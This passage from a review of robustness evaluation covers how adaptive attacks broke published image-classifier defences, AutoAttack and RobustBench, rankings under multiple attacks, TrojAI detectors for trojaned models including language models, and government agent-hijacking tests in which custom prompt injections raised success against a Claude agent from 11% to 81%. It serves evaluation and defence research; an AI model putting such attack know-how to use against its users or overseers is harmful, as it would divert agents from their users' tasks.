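One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any one point is useless. Its developers ran PGD for up to 40 steps and also tried transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the image, which smoothed out these changes, and ran their attack for 100 steps. Their attack reduced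 accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for a network with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to 0% for one without it.

*The Odds are Odd* proposes another defence, which tries to detect attacked images by adding noise to an image and measuring how much the model's scores shift. It assumes that attacked images are less stable than ordinary ones. This holds for the usual attacks. PGD produces images on which the model is abnormally confident, and attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images at the very edge of a class. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until the model gave it the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The detection rate dropped from a claimed 71.4% to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it dropped to zero, below the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary images.

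A third defence failed partly because its code took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm. These operations cancel out, so they had no effect on the answers, but their rounding errors ruined the gradients. Removing the two operations broke the defence. A fourth defence was so random that it misclassified an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, and an attacker could resubmit the same image until it was misclassified.

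The researchers picked these 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. However, they did not drop any defence that held up, and all but one of the teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked (the other did not reply). The researchers claimed that the evidence for the ideas was worthless, not the ideas themselves.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. But their attacks all combined existing techniques, and most were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried. The developers had not looked carefully at which part of each defence to aim at and what the attack should maximise.

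### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein set out to build a suite that would catch most weak defences without such work. They found two common faults in how researchers used PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice can ruin the attack. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, stops working when a model is extremely confident. If a developer multiplies all of a model's scores by 1,000, the model's answers stay the same, but its probability for the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes zero.

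Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them whenever progress stalls, for instance when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss. After each cut it goes back to the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
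- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients.

In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 5 and 1, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and the bottom alike and leaves the loss at −0.5, so the trick that defeats cross-entropy has no effect.

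AutoAttack counts an input as correct only if the model survives all four attacks on it. The results for the Mądry network, for defences by Pang and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, and for a k-Winners-Take-All network from Xiao and colleagues show why this matters:

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
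| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model. A tester who used only the first attack would have ranked Pang's network far above Mądry's. Averaging the results would not have fixed this. Chan's network would get a respectable 33%, because two of the attacks work poorly on it. For Xiao's network, the combined figure is lower than the figure for any single attack, because a gradient attack succeeds on some images where Square Attack fails.

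Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with no random parts. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts. A slightly modified AutoAttack also gave lower accuracies for all nine models tested that had random parts.

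They called AutoAttack a minimal test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. For example, the paper on Xiao's network claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times from different random starts instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on another network of this design. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks exposed most of the overstatement, but a reader could still have taken 18.5% as evidence of some real protection.

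### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard, started in 2020, that ranks image classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers keep AutoAttack reliable by limiting which defences can enter. A model's gradients must not be generally zero, it must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies. These rules exclude the three kinds of hidden gradient that Athalye and colleagues described.

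Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained model, so that the maintainers can run the attacks themselves. They may enter a model temporarily without sharing it if they run AutoAttack on it, but the leaderboard then marks the result as unverified. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 8 for $\ell_\infty$ changes and 0.5 (on the 0 to 1 scale) for $\ell_2$ changes.

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, since a black-box attack shouldn't be stronger than they are. Next to the accuracy under AutoAttack, the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found by any method. The two figures are very close for conventional models. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% as its lowest by any method. AutoAttack is therefore good evidence of robustness for the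 models that meet the entry rules, most of which use adversarial training.

Croce and colleagues admit that the rules bias the leaderboard towards defences that are easy to test. Randomised smoothing breaks the second rule, and JPEG compression would probably break the first because it rounds values. According to RobustBench's software page, the maintainers accept certified models, but the leaderboard shows these models' accuracy under attack, not their certified accuracy.

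*VanillaBench* (2026) describes the leaderboard as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack remains its standard tool. The top CIFAR-10 score rose slowly, by less than five points in about three years, to 71.07%, on small pictures and a single kind of change. That score came from a network trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, and it appears in a copy of the table in *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website that seems to date from about 2024.

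Recent criticism mostly concerns what the leaderboard leaves out. *VanillaBench* objects that the leaderboard has no undefended models for comparison, so readers can't see how much each defence reduces ordinary accuracy. GARD's scores at least included the undefended model's accuracy. The newest defences reduce ordinary accuracy less than early ones did, but the loss is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

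*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used a milder test than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10%, which made those models hard to tell apart. The milder test is reasonable for measuring how sensitive ordinary models are, but it is a poor measure of security because a real attacker would not choose the milder attack. Two of the changes the paper studied seemed to improve robustness under the milder test but had no effect under AutoAttack, although the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

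Other papers trust AutoAttack a little too much. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that hidden gradients are unlikely to inflate its results, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This is probably right for an ordinary network with adversarial training, but it doesn't hold in general. AutoAttack also included Square Attack when it overestimated the robust accuracy of Xiao's network at 18.5%.

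*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that automatically combines attacks from AutoAttack's parts. A better search through known attacks lowers the upper limit on a defence's measured robustness, but it does not include an analysis of where a new defence is weak. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to how the tester sets up and codes the attack.

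### Can published attacks test a new defence fairly?

GARD used only published attacks. Researchers publish adaptive attacks, those designed for a specific defence, once they can read about that defence. If a GARD team finished a defence a month before an evaluation, no outsider had yet attacked it, so no published attack could have been designed for it. Adding new attacks to the suite as they appeared would have helped to test defences based on older ideas, but much less those based on new ones.

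However, the rule did not necessarily prevent strong tests. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences with tools other researchers had already published, and the main methods for dealing with hidden gradients were public before GARD began. The testbed team could have used these tools and methods, provided the programme did not count a new combination of them as a new attack. DARPA's call for proposals allowed the team to adapt attacks to a scenario but did not mention adapting them to each defence. Armory includes adaptive attacks in its tests of image classifiers and speaker identification, so GARD's testers went further than the call required on at least some tasks.

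The ban on new attacks was more awkward for the defence teams because, read strictly, it would stop them from designing attacks to test their own defences. They would then be left with the kind of evaluation that Tramèr and colleagues criticised, in which developers reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

There is still a good case for a fixed suite because it takes few resources to run, anyone can repeat it, and every team faces the same test. The result of an adaptive attack depends on who carries it out. If an evaluator spends three weeks on one defence and two days on another, the second may rank higher only because it got less attention. A complicated defence may also do well because nobody could work out how to attack it. Relying on volunteers is no better. RobustML, an earlier website that had no standard suite and collected outside attacks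 on published defences, received too few attacks to give an up-to-date picture of the field.

An evaluator needs both a fixed suite of attacks and skilled attackers. A sensible programme would run the suite on every defence and reject those that fail, since a successful attack is conclusive. It would then give skilled attackers the code of the best few defences, with the same amount of time for each, and publish both results, as RobustBench does with its two columns. GARD probably had enough people and time to do this. Tramèr's team had four members and attacked 13 defences, while GARD had about 15 partner organisations and ran for four years.

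GARD's scenarios could also limit the attacker's computing power, but Athalye and colleagues reject such artificial limits. They argue that if an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, the second defence is no more robust. They are right when the attacker has a copy of the model and plenty of time to work on it. Limits make more sense when the attacker must send queries to someone else's system, which may detect and block them.

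Transfer attacks, which GARD probably relied on most in its first phase, are a weak test even when run well. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best ones usually succeed less than half the time, which is too rarely to disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. k-Winners-Take-All's developers, who had relied on transfer attacks, claimed exactly 50%.

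## How a ranking changes with the attacks chosen

Two defences can swap ranks when the kind of attack changes, even if the evaluator runs every attack well, because most defences protect better against some kinds of attack than others. In Armory's test on satellite pictures, for example, JPEG compression helped against the perturbation attack but not against the patch attack.

Suppose an evaluator measures the accuracy of two defences under three kinds of attack:

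| | Small change to every pixel | Change limited in total size | Patch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60% | 30% | 20% | 36.7% |
| Defence B | 45% | 50% | 40% | 45% |

Defence A leads under the first attack, and defence B leads under the other two and on average. A buyer's choice between them should depend on what the attacker can do.

If many attackers each use one kind of attack, the buyer should weight each column by how common that attack is. B gets 45% under the first attack and averages 45% under the other two, while A gets 60% and averages 25%. If the second and third attacks are equally common, A is better only when the first makes up more than 57% of all attacks. An attacker who knows the defence and can choose the attack will use the patch against either defence, so B is better, with 40% to A's 20%.

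A more persistent attacker may try all three attacks on every photograph and need only one to work. Nobody can work out from the table which defence is better against this attacker.

### Accuracy against all the attacks at once

The missing figure is joint accuracy, often called union accuracy, the share of inputs that a model gets right under every attack. Suppose the test has 100 photographs. If B is right on photographs 1 to 45 under the first attack and on 46 to 95 under the second, it gets no photograph right under both, and its joint accuracy is zero. If B is right on photographs 1 to 45 under the first attack, 1 to 50 under the second and 1 to 40 under the third, its joint accuracy is 40%. By the same reasoning, A's joint accuracy is between 0 and 20%. So A might lead by as much as 20 points, or B might lead by as much as 40.

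For *k* attacks with accuracies $a_1$ to $a_k$, written as fractions, the limits are

$$\max\left(0,\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i-(k-1)\right)\;\le\;a_{\text{joint}}\;\le\;\min_i a_i$$

The upper limit holds because a photograph that survives every attack also survives the most damaging one. Joint accuracy reaches the lower limit when the attacks' successes overlap as little as possible. The lower limit is useful only when accuracies are high. With accuracies of 95%, 92% and 90%, the attacks succeed on at most 5 + 8 + 10 = 23% of the photographs, so joint accuracy is between 77% and 90%.

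Multiplying the three accuracies gives a joint accuracy, the share of photographs that survive all three attacks, of 3.6% for A and 9% for B, but this is right only if surviving one attack is unrelated to surviving another. An easy photograph is probably more likely to survive all three. The evaluator therefore has to publish the result for each photograph, or at least calculate joint accuracy from them.

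Some researchers now do this. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a defence that combines several specialised networks, and reports joint accuracy under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-100, the defence kept 28.40% accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attack but only 18.23% under all three. It therefore misclassified, under at least one of the other attacks, more than a third of the photographs it had classified correctly under the $\ell_1$ attack. Two rival defences had joint accuracies of 15.86% and 15.21%. The new defence also led under each norm separately, so the choice of norm did not change which defence ranked first in this comparison.

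Joint accuracy also depends on the budget for each attack. *S2O* (2026), which describes an adversarial training method, reports joint accuracy for two sets of budgets. One allows an $\ell_\infty$ change of 2 and an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5, and the other allows 8 and 1.5. Both allow an $\ell_1$ change of 12. If one attack's budget is much more generous than the rest, that attack will cause nearly all the failures, and joint accuracy will mostly measure protection against it.

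### Attacks that the developer did not train against

A developer who knows which attacks are in the test can train against them. Kang, Sun and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019) to find out what happens when the developer doesn't know. They trained 48 networks, each against particular attacks, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then tested networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes against six other attacks, which added fog, snow or a noise texture, warped the image, changed its JPEG-compressed form, or made changes limited by the $\ell_1$ norm.

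For each attack, the researchers averaged a network's accuracy over six strengths and divided by the accuracy of networks trained against that very attack. A score of 100 means that a network does as well as those specialists. The table shows the networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score under $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Mean score under the six other attacks |
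|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The network trained with a budget of 32 is second of six under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and fifth under the others. Up to a budget of 4, stronger training helped against both kinds of attack. Beyond 8, stronger training made the networks worse against attacks they had not seen, probably because they had adapted too closely to one kind of change.

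The strength of the attack also matters. Kang and colleagues found that one network trained on $\ell_2$ changes seemed to resist slight warping but lost this protection under stronger warping. A tester who tried only slight warping would have concluded that protection against $\ell_2$ changes carries over to warping.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper around 2023, under the same title, with eight main attacks and the full ImageNet dataset. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of an effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, so the attacker gets the most harmful snowfall and not just a random one. The researchers also checked with human volunteers that people could still recognise the altered images. Two networks of the same design, ResNet-50, gave these accuracies:

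| Attack | Trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes | Trained on $\ell_2$ changes |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, budget of 4 | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| JPEG (changes the compressed form) | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic (warps the image) | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood (overlays a wood grain) | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch (shifts colours in horizontal bars) | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (overlays coloured shapes) | 0.7% | 0.3% |
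| Pixel (makes parts of the image blocky) | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor (overlays a noise texture) | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Mean of the last eight | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The first network does better under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but the second does better on average across the other eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline against unforeseen attacks.

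But the second network leads in this table only because of one attack, JPEG. Without it, the means are 10.4% for the first network and 10.2% for the second, and each network does better on four of the eight attacks. $\ell_2$ training also came out ahead in the 2019 version, but the six attacks used there included JPEG too. Even with eight varied attacks, a benchmark's ranking can depend on one of them, and readers can check this only if the researchers publish the result for each attack, as these did.

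An average can also hide a complete failure against particular attacks. A large network called ConvNeXt-V2, with no adversarial training, averaged 19.2% accuracy under the eight attacks, nearly twice the average of the ResNet-50 trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes. Its accuracy was 0.0% under both the JPEG attack and the $\ell_\infty$ attack, so an attacker free to choose either one would beat it every time.

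### The average case and the worst case

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ranked 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, once by average performance and once by worst performance. They used nine types of attack: the three norms, shifts of colour, two ways of moving pixels, two attacks on the JPEG-compressed form, and changes limited by a measure of how different two images look to a person. They ran each type at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks per model and 2,880 tests in all. To save time, they used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the three norms.

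Like Kang and colleagues, they divided each accuracy by that of a network trained against the attack in question. They then took the mean of the 180 ratios for one leaderboard and the lowest ratio for the other:

$$\text{average score}=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\qquad\text{worst-case score}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

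Here *K* is the set of attacks, *h* is the model, and acc\* is the accuracy of the specially trained network. The worst-case score uses the single most damaging attack for all images, so it differs from joint accuracy, which uses the most damaging attack for each image.

The three best models on the average leaderboard scored 67.8, 65.4 and 63.5, but none of them was in the top three for the worst case. The three that were ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the average leaderboard and had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models.

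Those three lead the worst-case leaderboard with scores of only 3.3, 3.0 and 2.5, so a buyer should not choose one of them for its rank there. If the specially trained network gets 50% right under some attack, a score of 3.3 means an accuracy of under 2%, while random guessing on CIFAR-10 gets 10%. The leaderboard ranks models that have all failed, as Dai and colleagues said, and they called protection against the worst case a big open problem.

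The attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The model with the best score under warping, 38.5, ranked only seventh by average score, so a buyer worried mainly about warping would have chosen badly by picking from the top of the leaderboard.

### Rankings within a single kind of attack

Rankings can also change when every attack is a patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences with 94 patches, which they made with 13 methods against 11 detectors. They did so partly because earlier researchers had used different settings, attacks and patch positions, which made their results hard to compare. In the main test, the patches were meant to hide people from the detector. The table shows average precision for people, as a percentage, for the four defences with the highest means:

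| Defence | Mean over all detectors | Lowest result | Mean on the YOLOv7 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | not listed | 65.1 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 77.7 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 72.7 |

NutNet ranks first on both overall measures, while PAD and NAPGuard each come second on one and third on the other. On YOLOv7, however, NutNet came eighth of the nine defences in this test, and the detector did slightly better with no defence than with NutNet. NutNet is therefore a poor choice for a buyer who uses YOLOv7, despite its overall lead.

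The ranking also depends on the score used. Some earlier researchers had judged defences by how accurately they locate the patch. NAPGuard was best at that, but NutNet, which was only average at it, was better at stopping attacks. Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks largely got past the defences, so even their own ranking could change under such attacks.

### The same problem beyond image norms

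Purification defends a model by cleaning each input before the model classifies it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification held up better than adversarial training when the norm of the attack changed, but worse when only the attack method changed. The result for purification needs some caution because the paper proposes its own purification method, and such defences can hide their gradients.

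Models that score text, such as those that rank search results, show a similar pattern. An attacker can swap words in a document or insert new text into it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training a model against one of these attacks did not reliably protect it from the other. Reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training, were a partial exception, as training them against inserted text also helped noticeably against word swaps.

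A similar gap appears in software that looks for attacks in network traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares how often four such detectors caught altered versions of familiar attacks with how often they caught attack families left out of their training. The best-balanced detector's detection rate was 23.5 percentage points higher for the altered attacks, and the least balanced detector's was 71.8 points higher. When the alterations were small and random, all four caught at least 99.9% of the attacks, so a buyer who saw only that test would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

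### TrojAI's detectors on models from other rounds

Trojan detectors have a similar problem, since they may work only on models like those they were developed on. TrojAI gave teams a new set of models in each round. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which the evaluators ran the detectors from three image classification rounds (round 2 in August 2020, round 3 in December 2020 and round 4 in February 2021) on the models from all three.

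| Team and round of its detectors | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 2 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 2 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| ARM-UCSD, round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 3 | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
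| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 3 | Good | Good | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 4 | Good | Fair | Good |

ARM-UCSD beat TrinitySRITrojAI on the round 3 models and lost to it on the other two sets. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors generalised best, though only some of its submissions in rounds 3 and 4 generalised. The evaluators regard the team's improvement from round to round as a success for the programme.

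The success is limited, because the detectors that carried over well did so only to earlier rounds, and by round 4 the teams had already worked on rounds 2 and 3. No detector carried over well to a later round. That test is harder and closer to a buyer's situation, since a real attacker may use a trojan that nobody has seen before. The evidence is also coarse, as the report covers three rounds of one task and presents the scores as coloured charts with a short description of each.

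Part of the reason may be that detectors react to details of how the model was trained. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors coped well with changes in the model's design and source data but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, to the model's accuracy and to the features of the trigger. Test models trained with different settings might therefore produce different rankings of the same detectors. The evaluators also found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which suggests that different teams' detectors catch different trojans. If so, a buyer may gain more from adding a second detector of a different type than from choosing the top-ranked one.

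### Trojans that work only some of the time

TrojAI's official test sets contained mostly reliable trojans, because NIST set a minimum success rate and excluded models that fell below it. An attacker who can try the trigger many times doesn't need a reliable trojan. The evaluators later tested whether detectors would still catch some of the rejected models.

The first experiment used models from an August 2023 round that answer questions about a text. To enter the official test, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well its trigger worked. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

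Reese and colleagues found no strong link between a detector's original score and how far that score fell. The main reason for the small median fall therefore does not seem to be that most of the detectors were poor and their scores had little room to fall.

The second experiment, on large language models from an April 2024 round, had a very different result. The official test required every trigger in a model to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams tied for first place with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. On 12 models whose triggers all fell short of 95%, the same four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance.

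A difference of 0.08 in ROC-AUC between two of these detectors would mean little, because with only 12 models a detector loses that much (1/12) by giving just one of them a lower probability than it gives any clean model. But to fall from 1.0 to 0.5 in this way, a detector has to rank six of the 12 below every clean model, which is hard to attribute to one or two odd models. The 12 may also have been alike in ways that made them unusually hard, so the experiment is good evidence that a detector with a perfect score can fail, but poor evidence of how often it would.

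The two experiments also differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. They used different models, tasks and detectors, and in the second the evaluators tested only each team's best submission because the detectors took so long to run. The trojans in the first experiment were, if anything, less reliable, yet the detectors still performed well.

These results fit NIST's caution that the leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset they were measured on and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". The main results table also shows only each team's best submission, which will tend to overstate the performance of teams that submit often.

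### What else has to be equal

Even with the same attacks, a ranking may reflect something other than the defences, often extra training data. The models in first and third place on MultiRobustBench's average leaderboard used the same defence, but the first had additional training data. It scored 67.8 against the third's 63.5, and its clean accuracy was 88.9% against 81.5%. The second-placed model used another team's defence and also had extra data (a million synthetic images), so the ranking does not show which of the two methods is better.

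Extra data can also change which method scores higher. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues found that training on $\ell_2$ changes scored 45.8% under their unforeseen attacks, compared with 41.5% for training on $\ell_\infty$ changes. With 50 million synthetic images, the scores were 51.2% and 51.5%, respectively. But they also halved the training budgets in the second comparison, so the data may not fully explain the change in ranking.

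The effect of model size depends on the models and the attacks. Without adversarial training, ConvNeXt-V2 averaged 9.8% under ImageNet-UA's attacks with 29 million parameters and 19.1% with 198 million. Dai and colleagues found roughly the opposite in adversarially trained ResNets, where the two smaller sizes generally did better than the two larger ones against a mixture of attacks. Evaluators can't correct for size with a simple formula, so they should test each defence on the same model where possible. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests the model's design, its earlier training and the training method as separate factors, using six datasets and 23 types of change, both ordinary changes and attacks.

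Computing power affects both the training and the use of a defence. Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the network got worse at resisting warped images. A developer who stopped training early would therefore do better on a leaderboard of worst-case scores and worse on one of average scores. In Zheng and colleagues' test, PAD's mean score was within half a point of NutNet's, but PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

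Some attacks may work better against some defences than others. Croce and colleagues warned that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same few public models from Mądry and colleagues that some attacks might have become specialised for them. RobustBench's shared collection, which had more than 80 models, makes it easier to develop attacks on a wider range. A ranking can also change with the strength of the attack. In *Beyond Accuracy*, rankings from the milder test and AutoAttack had a correlation of only 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order.

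The accuracies of two defences can be impossible to compare if the defences are allowed to reject inputs. Suppose one defence answers all of 100 attacked inputs and gets 50 right. Another rejects 60, answers 40 and gets 36 of those right. The second is right on 90% of the inputs it answers. It gives fewer right answers than the first, but only 4 wrong ones, compared with 50. It would be better for a system that can pass difficult cases to a person, but possibly worse for a car that has to act at once. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) handles this by plotting accuracy against coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, with the same attack budget for every defence.

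Researchers should also report clean accuracy separately. Some add it to robust accuracy to get a single score, as *S2O* does in one comparison, but a gain in one can then hide a loss in the other. TrojAI's fidelity score has the same problem.

### The figures a fair comparison needs

An evaluator who wants others to be able to check and reuse a ranking should publish, for each defence:

- clean accuracy with and without the defence, on the same model and data
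- accuracy under each kind of attack, at several strengths, with the attack's settings
- the lowest of these accuracies, and the joint accuracy
- the share of clean and attacked inputs that the defence rejects, and its accuracy on the rest
- the model's size, any extra training data, the computing power used in training, and the time per input
- for trojan detectors, the number of clean and trojaned models, how reliably each trigger works, and whether the team had seen models of that kind before
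- the number of test inputs or models, with the uncertainty in each score.

The most useful addition is a file with one row per input and one column per attack, where each entry records whether the model was right, was wrong or declined to answer. Anyone could then calculate joint accuracy for the attacks they care about or give more weight to the likely ones. For 10,000 photographs and four columns, the file needs only 40,000 entries.

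Such a file also makes small differences easier to judge. Suppose one defence classifies 450 of 1,000 attacked photographs correctly and another classifies 430 correctly. If the two differ on only 20 photographs, and the first is right on all of them, its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they differ on 400, and the first is right on 210 and the second on 190, chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

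## Government tests of language models and agents

A file with one row per photograph works for image classifiers because every defence faces the same photographs and each answer is plainly right or wrong. Tests of language models rarely have either advantage. They have still become urgent, because developers now connect language models to email accounts, web browsers and command lines so that the models can act as agents for users. An agent reads text that strangers wrote, and in a prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in that text to divert the agent from its user's task. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

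### What changes when the target is a language model

Researchers have no agreed perturbation budget for text. A photograph looks much the same after an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8, but deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while adding a whole page may leave its meaning intact. Testers therefore usually limit where the attacker can write, for example to the body of one email, and let the attacker choose the wording. Without a budget to vary, they can't plot accuracy against the size of the change, as they do for images.

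Testers also lack a standard attack as dependable as PGD. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes gradient attacks on language models as unreliable, because text is made of discrete units and a small change in wording can alter the answer unpredictably. People who write attacks by trial and error routinely do better than these attacks.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply to its user from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it concealed the attack. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it passed the program's check and scored more than 7 on every point. The researchers based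 that threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so nobody knows how much a threshold of 6 or 8 would have changed the results.

A judge's mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. If 0.5% of attempts succeed and the judge wrongly counts 0.5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be about 1%, twice the true rate. Nasr and colleagues warn that judging models can also be manipulated, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

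Developers also change their models between tests, sometimes without changing the name. A score therefore applies only to the version tested, and an evaluator who wants to compare defences tested a year apart may find that the version used in the first test no longer exists.

### What retries do to a success rate

An attacker whose first email fails can usually send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

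$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.10, all ten attempts fail with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 0.65.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% |

To hold the ten-attempt figure down to 10%, a developer has to cut the rate per attempt to about 1%.

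The formula can overstate the success of repeated attacks when *p* is an average over many scenarios. If an attack always works in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine, its average success rate is 10%, and repeating it ten times in each scenario still gives 10%. If it has the same 10% chance in every scenario, ten attempts raise the rate to 65%. For an attacker who repeats one attack, the true rate lies between these extremes, and an evaluator can find it only by running the repeats.

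### The American agent-hijacking tests

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, ran such repeats in hijacking tests that it published in January 2025. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the current version of its account of the tests, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, carries the new name.

The tests used AgentDojo, a free test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. In each scenario, the agent reads text containing an attacker's instructions while doing a task for its user. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results.

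AgentDojo's strongest stock attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in the workspace setting and tested them on the remaining tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they did not depend on details of the workspace tasks.

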